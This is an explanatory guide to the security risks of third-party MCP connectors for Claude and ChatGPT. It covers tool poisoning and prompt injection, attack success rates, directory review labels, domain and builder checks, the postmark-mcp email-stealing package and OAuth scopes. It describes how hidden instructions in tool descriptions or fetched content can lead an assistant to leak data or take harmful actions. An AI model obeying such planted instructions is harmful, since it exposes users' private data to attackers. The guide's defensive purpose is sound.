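Much of the improvement comes from training. OpenAI built GPT-Red to send an attack, see how a model responds and try again with a better attack. OpenAI trains its models on these attacks so that they learn to resist malicious instructions while still completing legitimate tasks. This makes the models less likely to obey hidden instructions but can't rule it out.

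Other protections work outside the model, such as filters that block a suspicious request before the model answers or stop the assistant partway through a task. These safeguards help, but they are far from complete. VentureBeat reported that in the screen-control tests of Opus 4.6, at least one attack had succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and in 57.1% with them.

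An assistant can also have rules about when to stop and ask the user. OpenAI gives Astra a confirmation policy that covers, for example, purchases and certain messages. In OpenAI's tests on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and its rate of data leaks was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. OpenAI also automatically monitors for harmful behaviour whenever customers use Astra with tools.

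Blockchain News describes an OpenAI feature called Safe Url, which is meant to detect when someone has tricked ChatGPT into sending conversation data to an outside party. ChatGPT then either shows the user what it is about to send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. This could stop a leak to an unfamiliar website, but it may be less useful against a hostile connector, because the user has already allowed the assistant to send requests to that server.

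### From a success rate to a risk

A low success rate can still add up over repeated attacks. Suppose each attack has a 0.4% chance of success, as with Fable 5, and the attempts are independent. The model's chance of resisting 100 in a row is then 0.996^100, or about 67%, which leaves about a 33% chance that at least one succeeds. A poisoned description may reach the model in every conversation that uses the connector, so a regular user could face 100 attempts within weeks.

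Real attempts are not independent, and test results for an older model show how much this matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gave Gray Swan's results for strong attacks after one, ten and 100 attempts. The middle column below shows what independence would predict from the first result:

| Attempts | Predicted chance of at least one success | Measured success rate |
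|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The measured rate rises more slowly because some attacks suit a model's weaknesses better than others. An attack that has failed 50 times will probably fail again. The two full runs by Shaikh and Montaruli support this, since 93.5% of the individual combinations gave the same result both times. If each result had been pure chance at the overall rate, only about 65% would have matched.

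So the 33% estimate is probably too high if a hostile connector keeps the same description and the user keeps the same model. Most such descriptions would keep failing against Fable 5, and a few would work repeatedly.

A careful attacker can do much better than 0.4%. Anyone can subscribe to the popular assistants, so an attacker can test many versions in private and publish only one that works. That version may then have a high chance of success against anyone who uses the same model, including the first victim. Shaikh and Montaruli gave every model the same fixed attacks, so their figures don't cover this kind of preparation. A new model or filter can stop an attack that used to work, but the connector's builder can rewrite the description after people have connected.

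### How common hostile connectors are

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many connectors are hostile. Researchers have scanned thousands of public servers, but an automated scan can't show what a builder intended.

Hasan and colleagues studied 1,899 open-source servers and reported signs of tool poisoning in 5.5% of them, according to Huang and colleagues. *Exposed by Design* (2026) examined servers that were reachable over the internet in July 2026. The researchers' tool fully audited 414 servers and flagged 47 of them, or about 11%, for tool poisoning.

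Neither figure measures the share of connectors built to steal data. The simple scanner described above flagged 7.2% of descriptions from servers with no known hostile content, mostly because one tool's description mentioned another tool. Other scanners work differently and may be more accurate, but false alarms at that rate could produce figures of this size even if every builder were honest. Scans can also miss hostile servers whose descriptions look clean.

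A scan also goes out of date quickly. In *Exposed by Design*, 193 of the 464 servers confirmed in one scan were missing from the next, three days later.

The largest of these scans covered 10,121 servers and 90,200 tools. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) reports that its researchers checked 150 of the scanner's findings by hand and confirmed 124. The findings were vulnerabilities, weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Honest builders often create these by accident, so the 124 confirmed cases are weak evidence of how many builders are hostile.

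The evidence for tool poisoning comes mainly from demonstrations. Invariant Labs, Trail of Bits and Kosman all built the malicious servers they tested, and Microsoft named no victim in its account of the finance department. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a study of weaknesses in open-source servers, similarly describes earlier research on server security as mostly theoretical analysis or tests with servers that the researchers had made malicious themselves. The postmark-mcp package did copy real users' emails, but it used ordinary code and no hidden instruction.

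None of these examples confirms a theft by tool poisoning outside a demonstration, but such thefts could have gone undetected. A victim may get a correct answer and never notice the leak. Even someone who discovers the theft may have trouble tracing it to a tool description, especially if the builder has since replaced the text.

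## What the warnings and review labels mean

Claude's connector labels show how closely Anthropic has reviewed each one. OpenAI reviews the connectors in ChatGPT's directory and makes users accept a risk warning before they add any other connector. Neither system estimates how likely a particular connector is to be hostile.

### Claude's three labels

| Label | What Anthropic has done | What the user sees |
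|---|---|---|
| Verified | Tested the connector's tools for quality and compatibility | A checkmark next to the name |
| Community | Screened the connector but not reviewed it in depth | A "Community" label, and a reminder before connecting |
| Custom | Not reviewed it | Usually a "Custom" label |

The verification checkmark means that the connector's tools worked when reviewers tried them and that the connector met the directory's policy at the time. Anthropic states that verification "isn't a security audit" and doesn't guarantee how a connector will perform.

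Anthropic used to make stronger claims about both Verified connectors and its directory as a whole. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Connector verification* defined a Verified connector as one the company had reviewed "for quality and security", and some guides may still repeat that definition. In July 2025, Anthropic called the directory a "trusted place" to find quality servers. Today a user can assume only that a listed connector has passed an automated scan.

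Every server a developer submits goes through that scan first. If it passes, Anthropic lists it as a Community connector by default. Anthropic may then select listings flagged as highly useful to Claude users for a slower review, in which people test each tool. Developers can't apply for this review. A Community label therefore doesn't mean that a connector failed a review, since it may just be new or have few users. But Anthropic selects connectors for the slower review by usefulness, not risk, so a Community connector that can delete files may have been checked no more closely than one that reports the weather.

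The label has little effect on what a connector can do. Once a user connects a Community connector, its tools work the same way as a Verified connector's and have whatever access the user grants. The exception is MCP Apps, connectors that show an interactive panel inside the chat. A listed MCP App can embed websites in its panel only if it is Verified.

Claude can also suggest a connector during a conversation. According to developer documentation that Anthropic published in May 2026, it can suggest any connector in the directory but never a custom one. A suggestion is therefore not evidence that the connector was reviewed more closely than others in the directory.

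### Names and logos

A custom connector's name is whatever someone typed when adding it. Any website can link to Claude's "Add custom connector" box with a name and address already filled in. Claude then shows a notice that the values came from an external link, and adds nothing until the user confirms. A fraudster could use such a link to offer a hostile server under a well-known company's name, so the user needs to check the address.

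A familiar logo can also mislead. If a custom connector's address is on a domain that matches a directory listing, Claude shows that service's name and branding instead of "Custom". Anthropic gives the example of a workspace address at Workato, a company whose software links business applications. Claude still connects to the exact address the owner entered and uses that server's tools. The logo shows whose domain the server is on, but Anthropic may never have looked at that server. This matters most on platforms where customers set up their own servers, because the person who wrote the tools may not work for the company whose logo appears. A workspace member who is unsure can ask the owner for the full address.

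When a service moves its listed connector to a new address, people who connected earlier may find theirs under "Custom". Anthropic advises them to remove it and add it again from the directory, which means signing in again. An unexpected "Custom" label can therefore be harmless, but it is safer to start from the directory than from a link in an email about the change.

### ChatGPT's warnings

To add a custom server in ChatGPT, a user enters its name, address and sign-in details, reads a risk warning and ticks a box marked "I understand and want to continue". ChatGPT then displays the tools it has found. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, the user must accept the warning for each server.

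Users previously had to turn on developer mode first. In June 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode* called this setting "powerful but dangerous" and said it was for developers who knew how to configure and test apps safely. The warning now appears when the user is deciding about a particular server, which is when it is most useful. The change also removes a step that may have deterred non-developers. Because the warning appears for every custom server, it can't help users tell trustworthy servers from malicious ones.

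In a company workspace, most people may never see the warning. On the Business plan, only administrators and owners can add custom servers. On Enterprise and Edu plans, they can also let selected members add them. Only administrators and owners can publish a connection to everyone else, and OpenAI makes them responsible for checking that it is safe and suitable. Other members find the connection in a list of approved apps and depend on the judgement of the administrator or owner who published it.

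OpenAI also uses an "Elevated risk" label, marked with an exclamation mark inside a shield. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the label in February for a short list of features. It applies to a whole feature, such as developer mode or internet access for the coding assistant Codex, and never to an individual connector. According to OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels*, these features have risks that the industry's protections don't yet fully address, most commonly prompt injection. OpenAI says it may remove the label when it decides those risks are reasonably under control.

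The label has a legal meaning that users could easily miss. OpenAI offers these features as optional early access, without the contractual promises (representations and warranties) that it normally makes for its services.

### The rules for listed connectors

OpenAI calls the items in its directory plugins, and a plugin can contain a connector, skills or both. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* and the directory policy published by Anthropic cover much the same ground:

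| Subject | Claude's directory | ChatGPT's directory |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | No hidden, obfuscated or encoded instructions | No text that conceals behaviour or overrides safeguards, encoded or not |
| Other connectors | No interference with Claude's use of other tools | No text that manipulates how the model chooses or uses other plugins |
| Personal data | Only what the tool needs, and nothing from Claude's memory, chat history or the user's files | Only the minimum, and no passwords, health records or full conversations |
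| Access to a service | Through the developer's own interface, or another company's if the developer has a legitimate right to use it | No plugins that are mainly unofficial connectors to someone else's service |
| Read and write labels | Required for every tool | Required for every tool |
| Money | No transfers | No transfers or investment trades |

These rules would exclude the best-known demonstrations of tool poisoning, such as Invariant Labs' calculator and trivia tool. Anthropic goes further in its criteria, asking developers to describe what a tool does without telling Claude how to behave.

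A rule keeps out a hostile connector only if the company notices the violation. For a Community connector, that depends on the automated scan. Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner missed more than half of their attacks. Anthropic's may be much better, but its published criteria don't include a detection rate. Many rejections are unrelated to attacks, and in April 2026 Anthropic reported that missing tool annotations caused 30% of rejections.

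Both companies also rely partly on the developer's word. Anthropic's *Submitting to the Connectors Directory* lists seven policies that a developer has to acknowledge, including ones on prompt injection and the collection of conversation data. This may stop an honest developer from breaking a rule by accident, but a dishonest developer can acknowledge the policies without following them.

OpenAI's identity checks are more specific than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* requires developers to verify their identity as an individual or a business, and the directory shows the verified name. Developers also have to prove they control the server's domain by placing a code there. Anthropic requires verified contact details and control of the addresses a connector uses, but its policy doesn't explain how it checks that control.

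For the review, OpenAI asks for a test account, a video and eight test cases. The plugin should complete a task in five cases and take no action in the other three, for example because the user has asked for something it doesn't support. This is a reasonable test of whether a plugin works and stays within its purpose, but it would reveal an attack only if the attack happened during the test.

### What a review can and cannot establish

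A reviewer can confirm that the tools work, that their definitions follow the rules and, at OpenAI, that a verified person or business submitted them. These checks make a crude attack harder, and the identity check gives OpenAI someone to pursue if something goes wrong.

A reviewer who tests a remote server from outside can't see what it does with the data it receives. A line of code like the one that copied emails in postmark-mcp would not change the answers the reviewer sees. The developer also supplies the test account, so a hostile developer could program the server to act harmlessly for that account alone.

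Reviewing a connector doesn't make the material it fetches safe. A Verified email connector will still deliver a message in which a stranger has planted instructions.

Reviews also go out of date. According to Anthropic, a developer can add, change or remove a listed connector's tools by updating the server, without resubmitting the connector. Anthropic promises "initial and ongoing reviews" in its policy, but in July 2026 its *Manage your listing after publishing* told developers there was "no scheduled re-review". Anthropic may still find a harmful change through monitoring or a complaint, but users can't assume that anyone has checked the current version.

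OpenAI scans listed servers every day. If the scan flags a change to a tool, ChatGPT keeps using the earlier approved definition, and a new tool stays unavailable until OpenAI approves it. Changes that pass the scan go live automatically. As recently as August 2026, an OpenAI staff member told jbrodriguez, in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, that even a small change to one tool description needed a new submission and review. Users now get fixes sooner, but people review fewer changes. Because the scan checks definitions, it could miss a change in what the server does with people's data.

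PromptArmor's *Claude and GPT connectors change every 9 minutes* reports that 37% of the connectors live on the two assistants changed in some way between mid-May and the end of June.

### Why the makers warn users

The companies that make the assistants don't run the connectors' servers. Once ChatGPT has sent data to a custom server, OpenAI can't control how the operator stores it or who the operator shares it with. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) tells companies to treat such data as shared externally, even if they have set ChatGPT to keep their data in a particular region. Anthropic advises users to read each connector's privacy policy, because Anthropic's own policy doesn't cover what the operator does.

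Another reason is that when an assistant deletes a file or sends a message through a connector, it uses the user's account and permissions. The service receiving the request may be unable to detect that it came from a hidden instruction. And since the builder can change the tools later, a user who grants access today is also trusting future versions.

Finally, the protections can fail, as both companies acknowledge.

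OpenAI's own guide shows that connecting only to servers from developers you trust, as is usually advised, isn't enough. It lists six ways a custom server could lead to harm. In four of them, trusting the developer doesn't make the user safe. For example, an attacker might plant instructions in a customer's support request, or use a different connector to make ChatGPT fetch data from an honest one. In the fifth, a trustworthy developer may still request more information than the user wants to share. Trust makes the risk minimal only in the sixth, where a malicious server would record data that ChatGPT sent in a search.

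### How Anthropic's advice has changed

Anthropic's warnings were more prominent when custom connectors were new. In May 2025, when the feature was in beta and limited to the Max, Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic's *About Custom Integrations Using Remote MCP* opened with a boxed security warning. The current page mentions near the top that Anthropic hasn't verified these services, but the details are in a section further down.

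Most of that section is the same as before. Anthropic still advises people to use trusted servers, limit permissions, watch for prompt injection and look out for changes in a tool's behaviour. It has added a warning that a shared key gives every member of a workspace the same access. But two pieces of advice from the 2025 box are missing:

- Add connectors only from trusted organisations that list them on their own websites.
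- Take precautions to isolate Claude from sensitive data.

Anthropic now offers custom connectors on every plan, with a limit of one for free users. It has dropped its most cautious advice while opening the feature to many more people, including some with little technical knowledge. Its models have become much better at resisting hidden instructions in that time, which may partly explain the change. Both pieces of advice are still worth following, because the first gives users a concrete way to check an address and the second limits the damage if the model follows an attacker's instructions.

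### Who should bear the risk

Critics argue that such warnings leave too much to users. In *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP*, Privacy International complains that the industry's answer to the danger is for users to "monitor" their assistants. The campaign group wants more than on-off switches and warnings hidden in documentation.

Willison doubts that warnings work even when people see them. In a September 2025 comment on *ChatGPT Developer Mode*, a discussion opened by meetpateltech, Willison noted that developer mode came with plenty of warnings but that people pay little attention to them. Willison was confident that most people trying out MCP didn't fully understand prompt injection.

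The makers reply that a warning is only one of several protections. OpenAI acknowledges in its whitepaper that it "does not vet or certify" custom apps, but says it trains its models to give trusted instructions priority, screens the text that custom servers supply, blocks known malicious domains and monitors tool requests. It can also disable an app that turns out to be malicious. In workspaces, an administrator has to approve new or changed tools. For people who want stricter limits, OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode, which turns off many connected features.

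OpenAI also argues that some people may be comfortable with the risk and should be able to decide for themselves. This argument has some merit. If Claude and ChatGPT accepted only reviewed connectors, a company could not connect its own internal database, and a programmer could not try out a server at home. In both cases, the person connecting knows more about the server than a reviewer would.

But the argument is weaker for someone who has found a connector through a link. They know whether they have heard of the company and how much they would mind losing the data. They usually can't judge the tool descriptions, which many apps don't show in full, or know how well the model would resist a particular attack. The assistant's maker can read every description, test its model against it and block the connector for everyone. Privacy International's complaint about hidden warnings applies less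 to the current products, since ChatGPT makes users accept a warning and Claude shows a reminder for Community connectors. But a more visible warning still doesn't give users the information they lack about the tool descriptions and the model's resistance to attacks.

Several layers of protection make an attack less likely to succeed, as the test results for newer models suggest, but they don't settle who should bear the loss when one succeeds. Willison writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that stopping 95% of attacks is a failing grade in web security. He also points out that the more promising defences are for developers building a complete application, and don't help users who combine tools from different sources. Their only option is to avoid combining all three parts of the "lethal trifecta".

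The current contracts protect the assistants' makers better than their users. OpenAI excludes features labelled "Elevated risk" from its usual warranties and tells workspace administrators that vetting is their responsibility. A developer who lists software in Claude's directory has to agree to cover claims against Anthropic that arise from it. A user whose data is stolen, however, would have to rely on the developer's terms or on the law, and with a custom connector the user may not know who the developer is.

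## Checking who built the connector and who runs it

A user about to add a custom connector usually has its name, its web address and a reason to want it, but a stranger could have supplied all three. The address is the first thing to check. If it doesn't belong to the service the user wants to reach, another party is involved, and the user has to find out who it is.

### Find the address on the service's own website

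The safest place to start is the website where the user already logs in to the service, opened by typing its address or using an old bookmark. Companies that run a connector usually describe it in their help pages or developer documentation, where a search for "MCP" should find it. Anthropic tells users to enter the server's address exactly as the provider documents it, including any path after the domain, so copying the address from that page is best.

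Links on the service's own website are more reliable than search results or messages. A fraudster can buy an advert that appears above the real service, publish a helpful tutorial or send an email about a new connector. An assistant that looks up the connector's address on the web may repeat one from a fraudster's page. If the service's site links to a project on GitHub, the project is probably the company's.

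If a connector's address is on the service's website, whoever controls the site chose to publish it. But an outside developer may have built the connector, and the company may not have checked it.

If the service's website doesn't mention the connector, the user should treat it as unofficial. Postmark, which delivers email for other businesses' software, tells customers to avoid any package presented as Postmark's that isn't in its official documentation. Documentation can lag behind a new product, so the user may want to ask the service's support staff. The user should contact them through the website, not through contact details that came with the connector.

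### Compare the domain exactly

The domain is the part of the address between "https://" and the next slash, and the end of it shows who controls it. OpenAI gives the payments company Stripe as its example of a service with an official server, at mcp.stripe.com. The owner of stripe.com decides which addresses can end in ".stripe.com", but anyone can put Stripe's name elsewhere in an address. All but the first of these examples are invented:

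| Address | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| mcp.stripe.com | Stripe, which owns stripe.com |
| mcp.stripe.com.example.net | The owner of example.net |
| example.net/mcp.stripe.com | The owner of example.net |
| stripe-mcp.example | The owner of that separate domain |

A fake domain may also differ by one character, such as a digit 1 in place of a letter l, or contain an identical-looking letter from another alphabet. Copying the address from the service's own page avoids this. If the address came from someone else, the user can paste it into a document, then search the document for the real domain, typed by hand, to see whether the two match.

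A matching domain is good evidence that the service controls the server. The padlock in a browser shows only that the connection is encrypted, and a thief's server can have one too. A domain that doesn't match isn't proof of fraud, because some companies run their servers on a second domain. Their documentation should confirm this.

Other domains belong to hosting companies. The sample server in OpenAI's guide for builders gets an address ending in replit.dev, which belongs to Replit, a platform where customers write and run their own programs. Such an address shows which platform hosts the server, but not who wrote the tools. Claude may also display a platform's logo on a server that one of the platform's customers set up.

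### Identify the builder and the operator separately

Anthropic advises connecting Claude only to servers "built and hosted by" organisations the user trusts. The builder and the operator may be different, so the user needs to check both. The server's domain mainly helps to identify the operator. To identify the builder, the user has to look at the documentation, the directory listing or the page where the code is published.

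OpenAI advises connecting only if you "know and trust the underlying application". On its own, that could mislead, because someone who trusts Stripe could still connect to a stranger's Stripe server. OpenAI clears this up with an example, recommending Stripe's own server over an unofficial one hosted by a third party.

Stripe already holds the payment records, and it also writes the official server's tool descriptions and runs the program. Connecting to that server gives the assistant's maker access to some of the records but doesn't involve another company. An unofficial server needs access to the user's Stripe account, and its operator can see the customer names and payments that pass through. The operator may be honest, and its server may have better features, but the user has to trust it as well as Stripe with these records, and Stripe has little reason to compensate the user for any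 loss the operator causes.

Other arrangements fall between these two:

| Arrangement | Builder | Operator | Whom the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service's own remote server | The service | The service | The service, which already has the data |
| The service's published code on another company's server | The service, unless the other company has changed the code | The other company | Both |
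| An unofficial remote server | A third party | Usually the same third party | The third party as well as the service |
| A package the user installs | Whoever wrote it | The user | The author, and whoever uploaded that copy |

If you install a connector as a package, the person who uploaded it may not be its author. Anyone can copy open source code, change it and publish the result under a similar or identical name.

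### Look for someone who can answer for the connector

When the service doesn't run the server itself, the user needs to know who would be responsible if something went wrong. A serious company normally publishes its legal name, a privacy policy and a way to report security problems. The software's release history should also show that someone maintains it. Popularity and open source code are weaker evidence than people often assume.

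| Evidence | What it establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A legal name that appears in an official company register | A company with that name exists | A fraudster can borrow a real company's name or register a new one cheaply |
| A privacy policy that covers the connector | What the operator promises to do with the data | The server may not work as promised |
| A security contact | Where to report a flaw | Nobody may read the reports |
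| Regular releases and replies to bug reports | Someone is maintaining the software | A burst of releases can make a new project look established |
| Many downloads or good ratings | Other people have tried it | Users don't complain about a theft they haven't noticed |
| Open source code | Outsiders can inspect the published copy | The server may run different code |

A legal name is useful only if evidence links it to the server. The privacy policy should name the company, and the company's own website should mention the connector. If the policy names a different company or covers only website visitors, the user has no promise about how the operator will handle the data the assistant sends. The policy should state what the operator keeps from each request, how long it keeps it, and who else receives it.

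The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) notes that many popular servers no longer have active maintainers, including some that work with files, web browsers and office software. The people who built these servers may be honest, but nobody is fixing newly discovered flaws. The date of the latest release is therefore more informative than the number of downloads.

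Open source code helps most when the user, or a colleague who can read it, installs the exact copy that was inspected. With a remote server, only the operator can confirm which program is running. Publishing the code still counts in a builder's favour, because it gives independent researchers a chance to find problems.

### What the official MCP registry verifies

The organisation behind the Model Context Protocol (MCP) also runs a public list of servers, the MCP Registry, with backing from Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft. The registry is still in preview. Users are more likely to see its data in another company's marketplace, because the organisation intends marketplaces to collect the entries and add their own ratings or checks.

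Every entry in the MCP Registry has a name with a slash in it, such as io.github.alice/weather-server. The part before the slash is tied to a GitHub account or a domain, and the publisher has to prove they control it. According to the registry, a publisher who logs in with GitHub can use names that have their username before the slash. Only an organisation's owners on GitHub can publish under its name. The registry used to accept ordinary members, so anyone in an organisation could overwrite its entries.

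A company that wants to use its own domain goes through these steps:

1. It creates a pair of matching digital keys, one secret and one public.
2. It puts the public key in the domain's settings, or in a file at a fixed place on its website. Someone without control of the domain can't do this.
3. It signs its login request with the secret key.
4. The registry fetches the public key and checks that it matches the signature.
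5. The company can then publish under its domain written backwards, so the owner of example.com gets names that begin with com.example.

A name beginning with com.stripe would be good evidence that Stripe had published the entry. A name such as io.github.alice/stripe would show only that the publisher controls a GitHub account called alice. The publisher chooses everything after the slash, as well as the title and description, so a marketplace that displays only titles hides the part that the registry verified. *The State of MCP Registries*, by the security company SafeDep, shows the company's own entry, which has the verified name io.github.safedep/vet-mcp and the title "SafeDep Vet MCP".

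Verification also doesn't cover what the server does. The registry holds descriptions and pointers, not the software, and it leaves security scanning to the package libraries and marketplaces. MCP Registry's *Terms of Service* forbids entries that falsely imply a link with another company, but the maintainers can remove a false entry only after someone notices it. According to MCP Registry's *Moderation Policy*, people who use the data should "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

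The ownership checks have also had flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44428* (2026) describes one that could have let an attacker who controlled another copy of the registry publish under a victim's GitHub name. NVD's *CVE-2026-45781 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes another. The registry skipped its ownership check when the library that stored a piece of software replied that it was receiving too many requests, so a publisher could attach their own verified name to software they didn't control. Version 1.7.9 of the registry fixed this.

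Most users can use a registry entry to confirm what they found on the service's website, but it doesn't replace that check. A missing entry proves little, because a company can run an official server without listing it.

### When the service has no official server

Many smaller services don't have a connector. If a dental practice wants Claude to read its appointment system and the system's maker doesn't offer one, the practice could use an intermediary, a company whose server passes requests on to other companies' services. In 2025, Anthropic gave the example of Zapier, whose server could connect Claude to thousands of apps.

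The practice would authorise the intermediary to use its appointment account, and the intermediary would store the credential. When someone asked Claude about tomorrow's bookings, Claude would send a request to the intermediary, which would translate it for the appointment system and send back the answer. The intermediary could therefore see the patients' names. It could also usually keep using the credential until the practice withdrew it, even when no conversation was open.

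OpenAI accepts this arrangement because few official servers are available. It tells users to review how the intermediary uses their data and verify that they can trust it before connecting. It doesn't explain how to verify that, but the appointment system's website is again the best place to start. If the maker lists the intermediary as a partner, the two companies at least acknowledge each other. If it doesn't, the practice can ask the maker whether it permits such access and whether it is planning an official connector.

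The intermediary needs a closer look than the service's official operator because it is a new recipient of the data. Its privacy policy should explain whether it stores the content of requests or only a record that they took place. A practice with patient records may also need a contract with the intermediary, which isn't possible if the company won't identify itself.

Even an honest intermediary can introduce a technical weakness. The Model Context Protocol's guidance for developers describes the "confused deputy" problem, in which an attacker tricks a server that has legitimate access into using it on the attacker's behalf. With an intermediary, the attacker may be able to obtain a login code for the user's account at the other service without the user's proper consent. Because users can't test for this from outside, they have good reason to prefer an intermediary with a security contact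 and a history of fixing flaws over an individual's side project.

An established intermediary has more to lose from a scandal, but it is also a more attractive target because it holds credentials for many customers. If the practice only needs the assistant to analyse last month's bookings, it can export them to a file, remove the names and upload the file directly to the assistant, so that the intermediary receives nothing.

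### The postmark-mcp case

In September 2025, the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. This was postmark-mcp, the package mentioned earlier that copied its users' outgoing emails to an attacker. It was on npm, a public library that developers install software from.

Postmark had published a genuine MCP server on GitHub. Someone using the npm account "phanpak" copied the code and uploaded it to npm under the same name. The account looked credible. It had 31 other packages, according to Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025), and Koi traced it to a software engineer in Paris with a real name and a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) also judged that the profile seemed to belong to a genuine developer.

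The package worked properly up to version 1.0.15. The line that copied emails first appeared in version 1.0.16, so anyone who had inspected an earlier version would have found nothing wrong. Koi tried to contact the developer, who didn't reply but deleted the package from npm.

The package appears to have been harmless for only about two days. Snyk found that the first version appeared on 15 September, and The Hacker News' *First Malicious MCP Server Found* (2025) dates the malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. Koi says the developer earned people's trust through the fifteen good versions before it, and Postmark's account is similar. But with such a short record, the package's credibility must have come mainly from Postmark's name, working code and a respectable profile.

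The number of victims is unknown. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and, assuming that a fifth of them led to active use, guessed that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through the package. The Hacker News reported a total of 1,643 downloads, and automated systems that copy or scan new packages may account for some of them.

Several of the usual checks would have missed the problem here. The publisher looked like a real person, the downloads looked healthy, and the code on GitHub was clean because it was Postmark's own. Snyk recommends its own scanner in the same post, but acknowledges that scanning the tool descriptions wouldn't have helped either.

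A user who started from the documentation on Postmark's website would not have found the package, because the company had not published its server on npm before the incident. Semgrep also concludes that using the genuine version from GitHub would have avoided the attack. The release dates were another warning, since a package presented as an established company's had apparently gone through more than fifteen versions in two days. ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, a scan report on the earlier version 1.0.9, also flagged that the software didn't declare where its source code was kept. That is a weaker sign, because honest developers sometimes leave this out too.

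Some packages still have misleading names. OSV's *MAL-2026-11472* (2026), a record in a public database of flawed and malicious software, describes an npm package called mcp-server-boilerplate that had nothing to do with MCP. The package collected the email addresses of people who installed it.

### How OWASP and government advice differs

OpenAI and Anthropic write their guidance mainly for people deciding whether to connect to a server. Both treat the trustworthiness of the organisation behind the server as the first consideration, but neither treats it as enough. Independent guidance focuses more on limiting the damage if a trusted server turns out to be unsafe.

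OWASP, a non-profit whose software security advice is widely used, published *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* in 2025. The guide covers how to find servers safely, along with formal approval procedures, minimal access and human oversight. SC Media's *MCP servers emerge as new supply chain risk as real attacks accelerate* reduces the guide to three principles: understanding a server's privileges, restricting and checking its behaviour, and continuing to monitor it. Some of this work, such as ongoing monitoring, can only be done after connecting.

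The NSA's stricter guidance tells organisations that already audit code to apply their most stringent review to MCP servers, especially new ones. It recommends separating servers that handle public information from those that handle sensitive records, and filtering what can leave the network. It also describes attackers substituting their own tool for another with the same name, which worked because the software found tools by name alone. For general advice on AI systems that take actions, it refers readers to *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, led by Australia's cyber security agency.

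Someone who can't inspect or confine a program is usually safer with the service's official remote server than with a local one. The NSA recommends a local server for private data because the data is then less likely to leak to an outside operator, but this advice could mislead an ordinary user. It suits an organisation that can inspect the code and confine the program. However, postmark-mcp was itself a package that people installed, and a local server can reach most of the files on a personal computer.

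The NSA recommends keeping an inventory of every server in use, with its version and known security problems. For a small team with five connectors, a shared document would be enough. For each connector, it could also record who built it, who runs it, where the owner found the address, and who approved the connection.

### What a trustworthy builder does not protect against

These are the six risks from OpenAI's guide in shortened form, with its advice for each:

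| Risk | Does trusting the developer make it safe? | OpenAI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker plants instructions in material the connector fetches | No | Avoid connectors that may contain text from untrusted people |
| The connector asks for more information than it should | Not necessarily | Review what each tool requests |
| Instructions from another source make ChatGPT fetch private data through the connector | No | Limit who can use connectors with sensitive data |
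| Instructions from another source make ChatGPT leak data through a write action | No | Review each write action |
| A malicious connector records private data that ChatGPT sends in a read request | Largely, and the remaining risk is "likely minimal" | Use only developers you trust |
| Instructions from another source trigger a harmful write action | No | Review each write action and limit access |

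A connector can be used to leak private data even if its builder is honest. In OpenAI's example, an attacker uses one connector to give ChatGPT hidden instructions. ChatGPT then collects private data and uses a second connector to write it to a company's customer support system, where the attacker can see it. The second connector works as its builder intended.

Checking the builder is more useful than the rows above indicate. Trust largely removes only one of the risks they list, but none of them covers hostile text in the tool definitions. The builder's honesty matters most there, because the builder writes those definitions.

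An honest builder can also lose control of its software. In November 2025, OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) listed as malicious three versions of the MCP server package from Postman, a company that makes tools for software developers. The record links them to Shai-Hulud, an attack that compromised packages from several well-known publishers, including Zapier. The malicious versions appeared under Postman's own name on npm, unlike postmark-mcp, which was a copy under a borrowed name. Even a user who had confirmed the publisher could have installed one of the malicious Postman versions.

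## Checking what the connector asks for

Even a reputable builder can lose control of its software, so the user also needs to limit what a connector can reach. The sign-in screen shows the permission scopes, and the assistant's settings show the tools. Scopes limit what the server can do in the user's account, while tool settings limit what the assistant can request from the server. An intermediary with permission to send email can still do so after the user blocks the "send" tool in Claude, so it's best to refuse unnecessary access at sign-in.

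### What common permissions allow

Google describes three levels of access that an outside company can request. The lowest covers the user's basic profile (name, email address and picture). Permission to view data also lets the company copy it, and withdrawing the permission doesn't delete the copies. Permission to manage data lets the company edit, create and delete it.

Individual scopes are more specific. Google lists these for Gmail, among others:

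| Scope | What it allows | Google's category |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.labels | See and edit labels | Non-sensitive |
| gmail.send | Send email as the user | Sensitive |
| gmail.metadata | See labels and headers, but not the text of messages | Restricted |
| gmail.readonly | Read messages and settings | Restricted |
| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send email | Restricted |
| gmail.modify | Read, write and send email, but not permanently delete it | Restricted |
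| Full access | Read, write, send and permanently delete email | Restricted |

A connector that summarises email needs to read messages but not send them. One that emails a weekly report may only need to send. Google tells developers to request full access only if their software must delete mail immediately and permanently, so full access is far more than a summarising connector needs.

Google's permission categories determine how closely it checks the developer, but they are a poor guide to what could go wrong. Sending email is in a lower category than reading it, although a connector that can send email could write to the user's clients in the user's name. Google's *Restricted Scopes* also puts read-only access to Google Drive in the same category as full access.

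Scope names can also be misleading. The "compose" scope allows sending as well as drafting, though its name suggests only drafting. Expensify, an expense service, has a scope called mcp:tools, which gives the assistant read access to the user's Expensify data. The description under a scope's name is usually more informative than the name.

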